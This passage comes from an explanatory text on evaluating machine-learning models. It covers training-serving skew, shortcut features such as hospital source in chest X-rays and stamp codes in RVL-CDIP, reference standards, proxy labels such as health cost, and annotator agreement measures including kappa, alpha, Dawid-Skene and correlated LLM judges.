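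A high mismatch rate does little harm if the model barely uses the feature. Ötles and colleagues therefore took the live data from the first half of their trial, replaced one group of features at a time with the research-database values, and recomputed the AUROC. Replacing the medication history raised it from 0.769 to 0.787, while replacing the vital signs lowered it by 0.003. Even past medications could differ between the two versions, because the live feed had to combine old records from the research database with recent ones that had not yet arrived there, and because the codes that identify earlier inpatient stays could change.

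Comparing final scores takes less work and also tests the software that runs the model. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes how engineers rescored logged sessions offline and compared the results with the live scores. They found many bugs in the live system, and fixing them brought the two sets of scores closer together. If the features match but the scores differ, the fault is in the model software.

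All these comparisons require an accurate offline reconstruction of what the model received. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *USDB*, explain why this is difficult at ByteDance, whose apps TikTok and Douyin recommend videos from each user's past actions. Suppose a user performs actions 2 to 8, but network delays hold up actions 4 and 5. The live model receives only 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. Engineers who later rebuild the history from timestamps get all seven actions. Including the two late actions causes both leakage, because they had not arrived when the model made its prediction, and skew, because the rebuilt history differs from the one the live model used.

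ByteDance numbers each action on arrival and saves, with each prediction, the range of numbers that the model saw. Actions 4 and 5 arrived later and so have higher numbers, which engineers can use to leave them out when rebuilding the history. Over two hours, 97% to 100% of rebuilt histories matched the live input completely when engineers used the arrival numbers, compared with 16% to 25% when they did not. One extra action in a history of thousands counts as a mismatch, so these percentages do not directly measure lost accuracy. But Zhu and colleagues say that models at ByteDance often improve in offline tests and then do worse with live users, and they name inconsistent histories as a primary contributor.

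Developers can avoid reconstructing past feature values by building evaluation sets from the logged inputs. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) describes freezing feature values at prediction time as standard industry practice, and *Prompt Generation Technical Report* (2026) reports over 99% agreement between live and offline features with such a method. Complete logs of long histories are expensive to store, so ByteDance saves only the most recent part of each history and rebuilds the rest. Logs also contain only features that the live system already computes, so developers must still reconstruct past values to test a new feature.

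### Comparing distributions

Sometimes the team cannot match individual cases, for example because the evaluation set dates from last year. It can still compare how often each value occurs. For a feature with a fixed list of values, a simple measure of distance is the largest difference in any one value's share. For the depots:

| Depot | Offline share | Live share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
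| North | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Central | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| South | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The distance is 0.15, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.10 goes off. A new customer may be sending more parcels through South, which would be a real change in the mix. But the live system might also enter "South" whenever the depot field is blank. If 15% of all parcels have a blank field and all of those come from North, the shares would match the table. Finding out which explanation is right requires checking where a sample of the live parcels actually came from.

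A lower threshold catches smaller faults but causes more false alarms, especially in small samples. Only formal statistical tests account for sample size. Practitioners in two of the focus groups held by Leest and colleagues complained of many false alarms. One team reduced them by reacting only when several signals changed together, such as the share of empty values and the distribution of the model's outputs. In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) report a method whose alarms had, on average, 2.1 times the precision of earlier work in a case study at a large technology company.

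Two distributions can also match when most of the rows are wrong. Suppose a fault shifts the depot column by one row, so that each parcel gets the depot of the parcel before it. The shares stay at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, apart from at most one parcel at the ends of the table, and the distance is practically zero. If parcels from the three depots arrive in random order, the chance that a parcel still has the right depot is 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.38, so about 62% of rows are wrong. Comparing depot shares can't detect this error at any threshold, but joining the data by parcel number can.

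### What a team can check before launch

A team that has to choose a model before the live system exists has no live inputs to log, but it can use the same code and settings to prepare data for training and live use. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) describes a system for matching candidates to jobs in which both uses share one versioned configuration for turning records into model input. The version number lets engineers check that nobody has changed the settings for only one of them.

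The team can also run old photographs and raw records through the planned live software, on the hardware the depots will use, and compare the results with the evaluation set row by row. If the depots are getting a new camera, staff can photograph the same few hundred parcels with both the old and new cameras. For stored features, engineers can use the planned refresh interval to estimate how old each value is likely to be at random points between refreshes, then recompute the evaluation features with those delays.

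Old records are usually complete by the time anyone replays them, so this test misses late arrivals, outages and entries that staff later correct. To find those, the team has to connect the feed to live parcels and log what arrives, without showing the inspectors the scores.

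## Features that predict the label only in the test data

A feature can be known in time and have the same value in testing and in operation, yet predict the label only in the test data. Suppose the parcel developers were short of damaged examples and took extra photographs of damaged parcels at one belt, which is green while the others are grey. In the evaluation set, 60 of the 80 damaged parcels and 100 of the 920 intact ones were photographed on the green belt. A program that flags every parcel on a green belt would reach 88% accuracy, 37.5% precision and 75% sensitivity, the same figures as the photograph model. If the green belt carries 16% of next year's parcels and damages them at the same rate as the other belts, the program will find only 16% of the damaged parcels, and only 8% of its flags will be correct.

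Belt colour is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but not in the operating environment. The camera records the belt before the model makes its prediction, so there is no leakage. The live pixels match the stored ones, so there is no skew for a row-by-row comparison to find. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists other names, including spurious correlation, confounder and "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements.

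### How the hospital came to predict pneumonia

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. The paper attributes the gap to sicker patients and a more liberal labelling rule at Mount Sinai. A rule that ranked X-rays by hospital alone reached an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test data.

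A model trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled data, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part and 0.733 on the NIH part. Models trained at a single hospital did about as well on their own patients (0.802 and 0.750), so pooling did not make the model better at telling sick patients from healthy ones within either hospital. In roughly 73% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC, the positive case came from Mount Sinai and the negative one from the NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly.

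To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled test data and 0.732 at the third hospital system, in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the pooled data but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because the data there contain only 39 pneumonia cases.

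### Testing for a shortcut

The easiest test is to predict the label from the suspect feature alone, as in the hospital-only ranking. The parcel company could crop out the parcels and train a classifier on the strips of belt that remain. If the team doesn't suspect a particular feature, it can train a classifier to identify the source of each image. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that such a classifier told four public X-ray collections apart almost perfectly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. These detectors found shortcuts in one COVID-19 dataset, which computer scientists had assembled, and none in three that medical professionals had curated.

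A good score on this test shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a particular model uses it or that training taught the model anything about the source. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, predicted which site had produced a brain scan from the internal outputs of three trained models. The outputs of untrained copies predicted the site equally well. The raw scans did too, scoring 0.95 when shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points and not passed through any model.

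Evaluators can check whether a trained model uses a feature by removing the feature and scoring the model again. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) applies this test to brain tumour classifiers. The background of the scans carries strong information about the class, yet removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. Removing the brain instead lowered accuracy to between 26% and 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. These models mainly used the brain even though the background offered a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* (2025) reports the opposite for chest X-rays, where models did better without the relevant region than with that region alone.

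Masking cannot expose a shortcut in the part of the image that stays visible. *Mask of Truth* found no sign of a shortcut in its glaucoma models' scores on masked images, although other analyses pointed to a possible spurious correlation in one of the eye datasets. A drop in the score can also mislead, because the edited image may simply be harder to classify. A model that never trained on the dataset is a useful control. If its score holds steady, the edit has not made the cases harder.

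For questions about images, the removal test withholds the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5 scored 80.9% on image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 67.6% without the images. *MedQA-MM* (2026) also tests models on the answer options alone, since an unusually specific option can reveal the answer. It cautions that a model that succeeds without the image may still use images when they are available.

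A more direct test swaps the feature between classes. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal article 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined COVID-19 detectors built in a common way, with positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. They trained models on such data, then took a positive and a negative image and swapped the markers that show the patient's left or right side. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. At most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

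The random patches serve as a control, because any edit can change a model's output. Even with that control, a swap shows how a model responds to particular edited images, not how many of its test answers depend on the feature. *RoentMod* makes larger edits, using a generative model to add one disease to a normal X-ray. Existing models' scores then rose for other diseases too. Some diseases occur together, so not every such rise is an error.

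The remaining test is to score the model on data from another source, such as photographs from belts that contributed nothing to training. This test can be run without suspecting a particular feature, but many things change at once, so a drop in performance does not identify the cause. When DeGrave and colleagues tested their models on outside X-rays, the models lost half of their predictive performance. One possible explanation was that the outside COVID-19 cases had fewer visible signs of disease, but the gap remained when the team counted only cases in which a radiologist had noted such signs.

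A good score on outside data does not rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut may exist there too. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes a typical example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and the tube is visible on later X-rays. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so a model that detects the tube could score well at a new hospital and still miss untreated patients. The sepsis model similarly raised alerts after doctors had ordered antibiotics. Testing the X-ray model separately on patients without drains would reveal the problem.

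### Shortcuts in newer medical models

Foundation models, which developers train on very large collections and then adapt to many tasks, still pick up information about where an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined models for microscope images of tissue. It tested whether cancer type or medical centre had more influence on which 50 images each model treated as most similar to a given one. Cancer type had more influence in only one model, Virchow2. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the centre could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy from all but one of the ten models, and classification errors were traceable to misleading similarities between images from the same centre. Given Rahbar's result, those errors are better evidence of a shortcut than the accuracy of predicting the centre.

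A larger study by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues covers 20 pathology models. BIFOLD (2026), a Berlin research institute, lists it as a June 2026 publication in *Nature Communications*. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* gives the models' robustness scores as 0.463 to 0.877, with no model fully robust. Standardising the colours of the tissue stains and correcting the models' internal outputs did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) adds that averages hide failures, because even models that mostly group images by biology group some images mainly by centre.

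The evidence for chest X-rays is less direct. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) measured how similarly 18 models represent each X-ray. The source dataset alone explained 48% of the variation in similarity, while the 14 medical findings explained 10%. The source therefore still shapes what the models represent, but this doesn't show that their diagnoses are wrong. As with the brain-tumour models, a model can encode the source and still base its answers mainly on the right part of the image, so each model needs its own removal test.

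### A benchmark made from tobacco lawsuits

RVL-CDIP is the standard benchmark for sorting scanned pages into 16 types, such as letters, invoices and résumés. Its 400,000 pages come from documents that lawsuits forced US tobacco companies to release. The best reported accuracy on it is 98.8%. Larson and Leach (2026) audited the labels, the pages and how researchers use them in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*.

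The parties to the lawsuits stamped identification codes on the pages to keep track of them, and 92% of a sample of 11,200 pages had one. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to be of the same type, possibly because companies filed similar documents together, and about 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages begin with the digit 5. A classifier given only features of the code, such as its position, format and nearest numbers, sorted 69% of the test pages correctly, compared with 6% for guessing. It could not use these features on an invoice from another company, which would have no such code.

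Larson and Leach then painted over the codes in white. Donut, a leading model that reads the page image directly, lost the most accuracy, falling from 95.2% to 84.2%. The 13 models that the team trained lost between 0.1 and 4.8 points, far less than one might expect from the 69%, because the rest of the page usually identifies the type as well. Most models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP became slightly more accurate without the codes, so the edit had not made the pages harder to classify in general. The paint hid the characters but left a patch of predictable size and position, so the test may understate how much the models rely on the codes.

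The codes helped most where the labels were doubtful. On test pages that fitted no category, fitted several or had no category that could be settled on, the image models lost 12 to 18 points without the codes, compared with 2 to 4 points on the other pages. On the doubtful pages, the codes let a model reproduce the archive's label even when the page's content did not support it.

Near-duplicates also raise the score. About a third of the test pages (35.2%) have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data, such as the same printed form filled in for a different order. The true share is probably higher, because the detection method missed about one in six known pairs. When the team left these test pages out, models trained on the benchmark scored 1.8 to 4.2 points lower. The scores of five image models that had never trained on it changed by between −0.1 and +1.4 points, so the remaining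 pages were not inherently harder. Splitting the pages again at random would not help, because duplicates occur throughout the collection.

RVL-CDIP contains only images, so researchers testing text-based models must first extract the words with text-recognition software. Training and testing the same model designs on text from Amazon's Textract instead of the free Tesseract raised accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points. By comparison, successive generations of LayoutLM, a family of document models, differ by only 0.2 to 0.8 points in published results. The Textract experiment trained and tested each model on text from the same program, so it does not measure how much accuracy would be lost by switching programs after acceptance, which would be training-serving skew.

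### Correcting the defects together

Human reviewers checked all 400,000 pages in RVL-CDIP. About 10.5% of the labels are wrong by the audit's criteria, and automatic tools found fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones in the test set. For the joint correction, Larson and Leach fixed the labels where they could, dropped pages without a single clear label, removed the codes from both training and test pages, and left out test pages that had a duplicate in the training set. This reduced the test set from 40,000 to 23,132 pages. They compared the retrained models with the originals, using Textract throughout. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the 13 models, with each defect corrected alone and then all three together.

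| Model | Original | Labels only | Codes only | Duplicates only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image) | 89.3 | 92.8 | 88.5 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| BERT (text) | 92.3 | 95.7 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 93.4 |
| LayoutLMv3 (text, layout and image) | 94.8 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 93.0 | 96.5 |
| Linear classifier (text and image) | 93.1 | 97.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 96.0 |

Across all 13 models, the joint correction raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.9 points. The change was small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Wrong labels lowered the scores, while codes and duplicates raised them. Correcting only the labels would put AlexNet's accuracy at 92.8%, and removing only the duplicates would put it at 85.8%. Both figures are further from the jointly corrected 90.2% than the uncorrected score is.

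The separate effects do not add up to the joint effect. For AlexNet, they sum to a loss of 0.8 points, but the joint correction produced a gain of 0.9. One reason is that pages without a training duplicate have more wrong or unsettled labels (13.1%) than pages with one (9.4%), so removing duplicates from the original test set also raises its share of such labels. Another is that the codes matter less once the doubtful labels are removed.

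Wrong labels can also inflate a score when a model has learned the same mistakes from its training data. LayoutLMv3, trained on the original labels, predicted the old label for 76% of the 1,166 test pages that received a new one. Before retraining, its accuracy fell slightly on the corrected test labels, while the accuracy of most other models rose.

Dropping pages without a clear label makes the corrected test easier than real work, because offices still receive such pages. Larson and Leach collected 2,915 documents that belong to none of the 16 types and checked whether low model confidence would identify them. When the confidence threshold was set to accept 95% of the valid documents from new sources, the best of 13 models trained on the original labels also accepted 59.5% of the documents that belong to none of the types.

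The team also gathered 1,002 documents that do belong to the 16 types but come from outside the tobacco archive, most of them created digitally and after 2006. Image-only models trained on RVL-CDIP lost 14 to 28 points on these documents according to the audit's introduction, or 16 to 28 according to its abstract. SigLIP 2, an image model that had never trained on the benchmark, scored 54% on the RVL-CDIP test pages and 93% on the new documents. The new set contains only clear examples from 12 of the 16 types, so it is probably easier, which makes the trained models' losses more striking.

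Retraining on the corrected labels raised the image models' accuracy by 10 to 16 points on the new documents, but by at most 4 points on the benchmark's own test pages. The image models were still 9 to 20 points less accurate on the new documents than on the corrected test pages. The gap almost disappeared for LayoutLMv3, which also takes the text as input and reached 97.2% accuracy on the new documents.

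## What a label records and how far annotators agree

A test score is only as meaningful as the labels used to compute it. A label, such as an inspector's "damaged" for a parcel, is valid if it records what the parcel company cares about. It is reliable if a second inspector, or the same inspector a month later, would give the same parcel the same label. Inspectors who look only at the outside of the carton can agree on almost every parcel and still mark a smashed vase as intact, so their labels are reliable but not valid. Checking validity usually costs more than measuring agreement, because it requires a more accurate source than the label itself, while measuring agreement requires only a second annotator.

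### Reference standards

The procedure that determines a label is its reference standard. The parcel company could have one person look at the photograph, have three people look and vote, have an inspector handle the box, or open the box and test the contents. Each procedure can produce the label "damaged", but the label means something different in each case. A photograph can't show a break inside the box, so labels made from photographs leave out damage that the model can't detect, and the evaluation doesn't count missing it as an error.

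*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets used to test AI systems that read eye images. Typically, human graders set the label by looking at the same image that the system received. Of these datasets, 17% had one grader, 26% had two, and 25% had three or more. The number was not stated for the rest.

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review about inflammation at the roots of teeth, lists five guidelines that require researchers to describe the reference standard and the annotators. None of them requires the label to be obtained independently of the test under study. The review also mentions a label that identified only 27% of the cases found by histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope.

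Some studies let the tested system help set the labels it is scored against. The commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises the study for treating the majority opinion as the truth and counting the AI's reading as one of the opinions. With fewer than six radiologists per case on average, the AI's vote could settle a close case in its own favour.

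A more invasive procedure is not always a better standard. Doctors have traditionally used surgery to confirm endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere, but *The problem with the 'truth'* describes known limitations of surgery and histology as a standard. Doctors also cannot operate on everyone. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* used histopathology for the breast lesions that doctors had biopsied and the judgement of senior physicians for the others. Doctors mostly biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so the quality of the label depends on how the image looks. Evaluators can still use such a test set, but they should score the biopsied and unbiopsied lesions separately.

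### One model under three definitions of sepsis

Even when records are accurate, someone has to choose how to define the label. *TRIAGE* recommends re-evaluating a model under other labelling assumptions to see how much the results depend on that choice. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, published in April 2026, does this for version 2 of the Epic model. Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, ran the model on 198,494 patient encounters with the scores hidden from staff. The research team then labelled the same encounters in three ways.

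| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, model development | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 1.4 hours |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over all alert thresholds. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of encounters with sepsis.

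The hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3 labels, but its AUROC was highest for SEP-1. Precision was highest for Sepsis-3, partly because more encounters meet that definition, so more alerts are correct by chance. The AUPRC is about 13 times that of random guessing for SEP-1, 8 times for Sepsis-3 and 6 times for the Adult Sepsis Event, the same order as for the AUROC. Incidence doesn't fully explain the results, because the Adult Sepsis Event is more common than SEP-1 but has a lower AUPRC.

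The definitions also place the onset of sepsis at different times. Sepsis-3 dates it from a culture or antibiotics, while SEP-1 dates it from when signs of inflammation coincide with organ dysfunction. Some of the difference in warning time therefore comes from the label rather than the model.

None of the three definitions is simply the correct one. When checked against a review of medical records, the infection criteria in Sepsis-3 catch more real infections than those of the Adult Sepsis Event, but they also include more patients without an infection. The choice of definition should depend on how the model will be used. For example, a hospital that hopes to improve its SEP-1 quality figures needs the model tested on SEP-1 labels. If a contract required "an AUROC of at least 0.88 for sepsis" without naming a definition, this model would pass under two of the definitions and fail under the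 third.

### When cost stood in for need

A proxy label is a recorded quantity used in place of one that nobody recorded. In the best-known case, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future health costs, on the assumption that patients with the highest costs need the most help.

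The cost predictions were not biased towards Black or White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, probably because they faced more obstacles to care and had less trust in it. A model that predicted cost correctly therefore underestimated Black patients' need. The team calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

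Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label, and compared the 3% of patients each ranked highest.

| Training label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

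The models differ by only a few points in the costs and illnesses they capture, but the share of Black patients almost doubles from the first to the last. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the cost label would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is well measured and closely tied to the use of care. Choosing cost also made some sense because the care programme was partly meant to save money. A count of chronic conditions misses illnesses that doctors haven't diagnosed, but measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

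*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* turns the case into a question for evaluators: is the prediction target an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs? The parcel company would face the same question if it labelled parcels by refund claims. Suppose it delivers equal numbers of parcels to shops and private customers, and 50 in each group arrive broken. Shops claim for 45 of theirs and private customers for 15. The labels show three times as much damage among shop parcels, so a model that rates those parcels three times as risky will score well when tested against these labels. To find the mistake, the company has to open a random sample of parcels from both groups, including parcels that nobody claimed for.

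### Agreement beyond chance

To measure reliability, the company asks two annotators to label the same 100 photographs independently.

| | B: intact | B: damaged |
|---|---|---|
| A: intact | 90 | 5 |
| A: damaged | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90% of the photographs, which sounds good. Cohen's kappa compares this figure with the agreement that would arise if each annotator used "damaged" just as often but assigned it at random:

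kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Each annotator calls 95% of the photographs intact and 5% damaged, so:

chance agreement = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

kappa = (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

The annotators agree slightly less often than two people labelling at random. They agree only on intact parcels, which are so common that two annotators would usually agree on them by chance. They never agree that a parcel is damaged, even though the system's purpose is to find damaged parcels.

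The same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80 if half the parcels were damaged and the annotators agreed on 45 damaged and 45 intact ones, because chance agreement would then be 50%. Kappa is also unstable when one label is rare. If the two annotators had agreed on three of the five parcels that each called damaged, kappa would have been 0.58 instead of −0.05. The company should therefore publish the full table next to the coefficient and collect more damaged parcels for the comparison. It should also state the share of damaged parcels, because adding more changes kappa even if the annotators work as before.

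Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the whole pool differ. Of the 200 labels here, 190 are "intact" and 10 are "damaged", so two random labels differ 9.5% of the time. The annotators differ 10% of the time, which gives an alpha of about −0.05. Alpha, like kappa, is thus sensitive to rare labels. Its advantages are that it works with any number of annotators, with missing labels and with ordered scales, where it can count "slight" against "severe" as a larger disagreement than "slight" against "moderate".

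Researchers often judge these coefficients by fixed cut-offs, such as 0.667 for alpha, which don't account for how rare the labels are or how much agreement the task allows. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) computed alpha among human annotators for 20 datasets and found values from 0.01 to 0.90. Alpha was 0.88 for naming the objects in small photographs but 0.20 for spotting irony, so a value of 0.5 would be worryingly low for the first task and impressively high for the second.

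### Estimating true labels from the votes

If some annotators are better than others, a simple vote wastes information. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the annotators' error rates and the true labels together. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), their original problem was to infer patients' true responses from recorded answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, used the method in four steps, which look like this for the parcels:

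1. Make a first estimate of each photograph's true label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these estimates as true and work out how often each annotator calls a damaged parcel intact or an intact parcel damaged.
3. Estimate the true labels again, taking these error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle or a set number of rounds has passed.

In its full form, the method computes a probability in step 3. Suppose it has estimated that 8% of parcels are damaged, that annotator A flags 90% of damaged parcels and 1% of intact ones, and that B and C each flag 60% and 5%. On one photograph, A says "damaged" while B and C say "intact". The odds of damage are:

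(0.08 / 0.92) × (0.90 / 0.01) × (0.40 / 0.95) × (0.40 / 0.95) = 1.39

This corresponds to a probability of 58%, so the method sides with A against the majority.

Multiplying the terms is justified only if the annotators' errors are independent given the true label, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls conditional independence. If B overlooks a dent, that must not make C more likely to overlook it. When both miss dents in dim photographs, the method counts one cause of error as two pieces of evidence.

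A shared wrong convention does more harm, because the method measures only whether annotators agree, not whether they are right. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes it as "a popularity contest for labels". If B and C habitually pass crushed corners as intact, while A follows the written rule and flags them, the majority vote in step 1 labels every crushed corner intact. In step 2, A therefore seems to raise false alarms, while B and C seem faultless. In step 3, A's votes count for less and the wrong labels become more certain. Further rounds won't correct this, and neither will new annotators whom B and C have trained. The company needs a better reference standard for some of these parcels, such as opening them.

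*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three annotators in which assuming independence leads to near-certainty about the wrong label, even though each annotator's error rates are known exactly. The paper also proves that under some patterns of dependence, a fixed share of errors remains no matter how many annotators take part, even if each one does better than chance.

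Language models used as annotators show how strong the dependence can be in practice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took their majority as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. (Kohli avoided kappa here because it mixes dependence with how common the errors are.) A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

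9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The Dawid-Skene method reached an accuracy of 70.7%, compared with 72.0% for a simple vote. On three other datasets, the two methods' accuracies differed by less than a percentage point.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, because people disagreed about many of the sentences. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the latest, and the exact figures may differ for newer ones. Human labels also overlap, though less, and Kohli estimated that ten were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. *JABER* (2026) presents a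 quality-control method that, whenever annotators agree, estimates the probability that the label is correct and the probability that they share a bias, and updates both as new judgements arrive.

### Majority vote or adjudication

A majority vote takes little work and is easy to repeat, but it gives a novice's label the same weight as an expert's. In adjudication, annotators first label the cases independently, and specialists then settle the disagreements. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* describes an example from emergency intensive care. Three specialists, each with more than ten years of experience, diagnosed every patient without seeing the tested models' answers. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.82 for the main diagnosis. If all three agreed, their diagnosis became the label. Otherwise, a wider panel from several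 specialties discussed the case.

Adjudication is worth the effort when the disputed cases are hard and the specialists know more than the annotators. It can't correct a mistake that all the annotators share, because unanimous cases never reach the panel. Panellists can also defer to their most senior member, so they should write down their own answers before discussing a case.

In some of the eye-imaging studies, a specialist reviewed only the cases in which a single grader and the AI system disagreed. With two possible labels, this can raise the system's score but cannot lower it. The parcel model disagrees with the inspector on 120 of 1,000 photographs. If a specialist reviews those 120 and sides with the model on 30, measured accuracy rises from 88% to 91%. But the model and the inspector may have made the same mistake on 30 of the other 880 photographs, in which case the true accuracy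 is still 88%. To find out, the specialist has to review a random sample of the agreed cases too, without knowing which cases were disputed.

### Disagreement as information

Voting, the Dawid-Skene method and adjudication all usually end with one label per photograph, and many researchers object that this discards information. If six of ten annotators call a parcel damaged, the photograph is ambiguous, and a model that gives it a damage score of 0.6 arguably describes it better than one that gives it 1.0. Scoring against the majority label nevertheless favours the second model, whose squared error is 0, while the first model's is 0.16. Scoring against the full distribution of labels swaps these errors.

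The objection is strongest when groups of people differ for good reasons. The annotators of DICES-350, a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, belong to 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Omar and colleagues tested whether models could replace one of these annotators. Four models passed when the test pooled all annotators, which averaged out the differences between groups, but three of the four failed when it used only Latinx annotators.

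The counterargument is that a decision still needs a rule. The belt either diverts a parcel or lets it through, and the company can't count wrong decisions without defining the right ones. Omar and colleagues accept both positions for different purposes. Training or evaluating a model usually requires one target per item, whereas a study of people's perspectives needs all the annotators' labels.

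The parcel company can keep every individual label and also write down a rule for acting on them, such as "divert the parcel if at least three of ten annotators call it damaged". A low threshold makes sense if a missed breakage costs much more than an inspection. Majority vote is the same kind of rule with the threshold at one half, and the company should have a reason for choosing it. Six votes out of ten record opinions about a photograph, not a 60% chance that the contents are broken. To estimate that chance, the company has to open parcels with similar photographs and count how many contain a breakage.

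### What an annotation audit inspects

An audit of the labels begins with the written guidelines. The auditor checks which version each annotator used and whether it covers the cases annotators disagree on, such as crushed corners and torn wrappers. If the rule on wrappers changed in June, labels from May and July follow different definitions under the same column name. The auditor can also ask people who have never spoken to the team to label the same items using only the guidelines. If they agree with the team much less than its members agree with each other, the team is relying on habits that the guidelines leave out.

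The auditor then checks the annotators' qualifications. In the review of eye-imaging datasets, 84% came with some information about the graders, but this was mostly just their profession, and many publications described them only as "trained graders". A better record shows who labelled which items, what test each annotator passed beforehand, and the result.

Hidden control items look like ordinary work to the annotator, but their answers are already known from a better reference standard, in this case opening the parcel. The company should use about as many damaged parcels as intact ones and score the two kinds separately, so that nobody can do well by calling everything intact. It should also include hard cases, because almost anyone can spot a flattened box. Scores based on few controls are imprecise. An annotator who catches 45 of 50 damaged controls scores 90%, with a margin of error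 of about 8 points.

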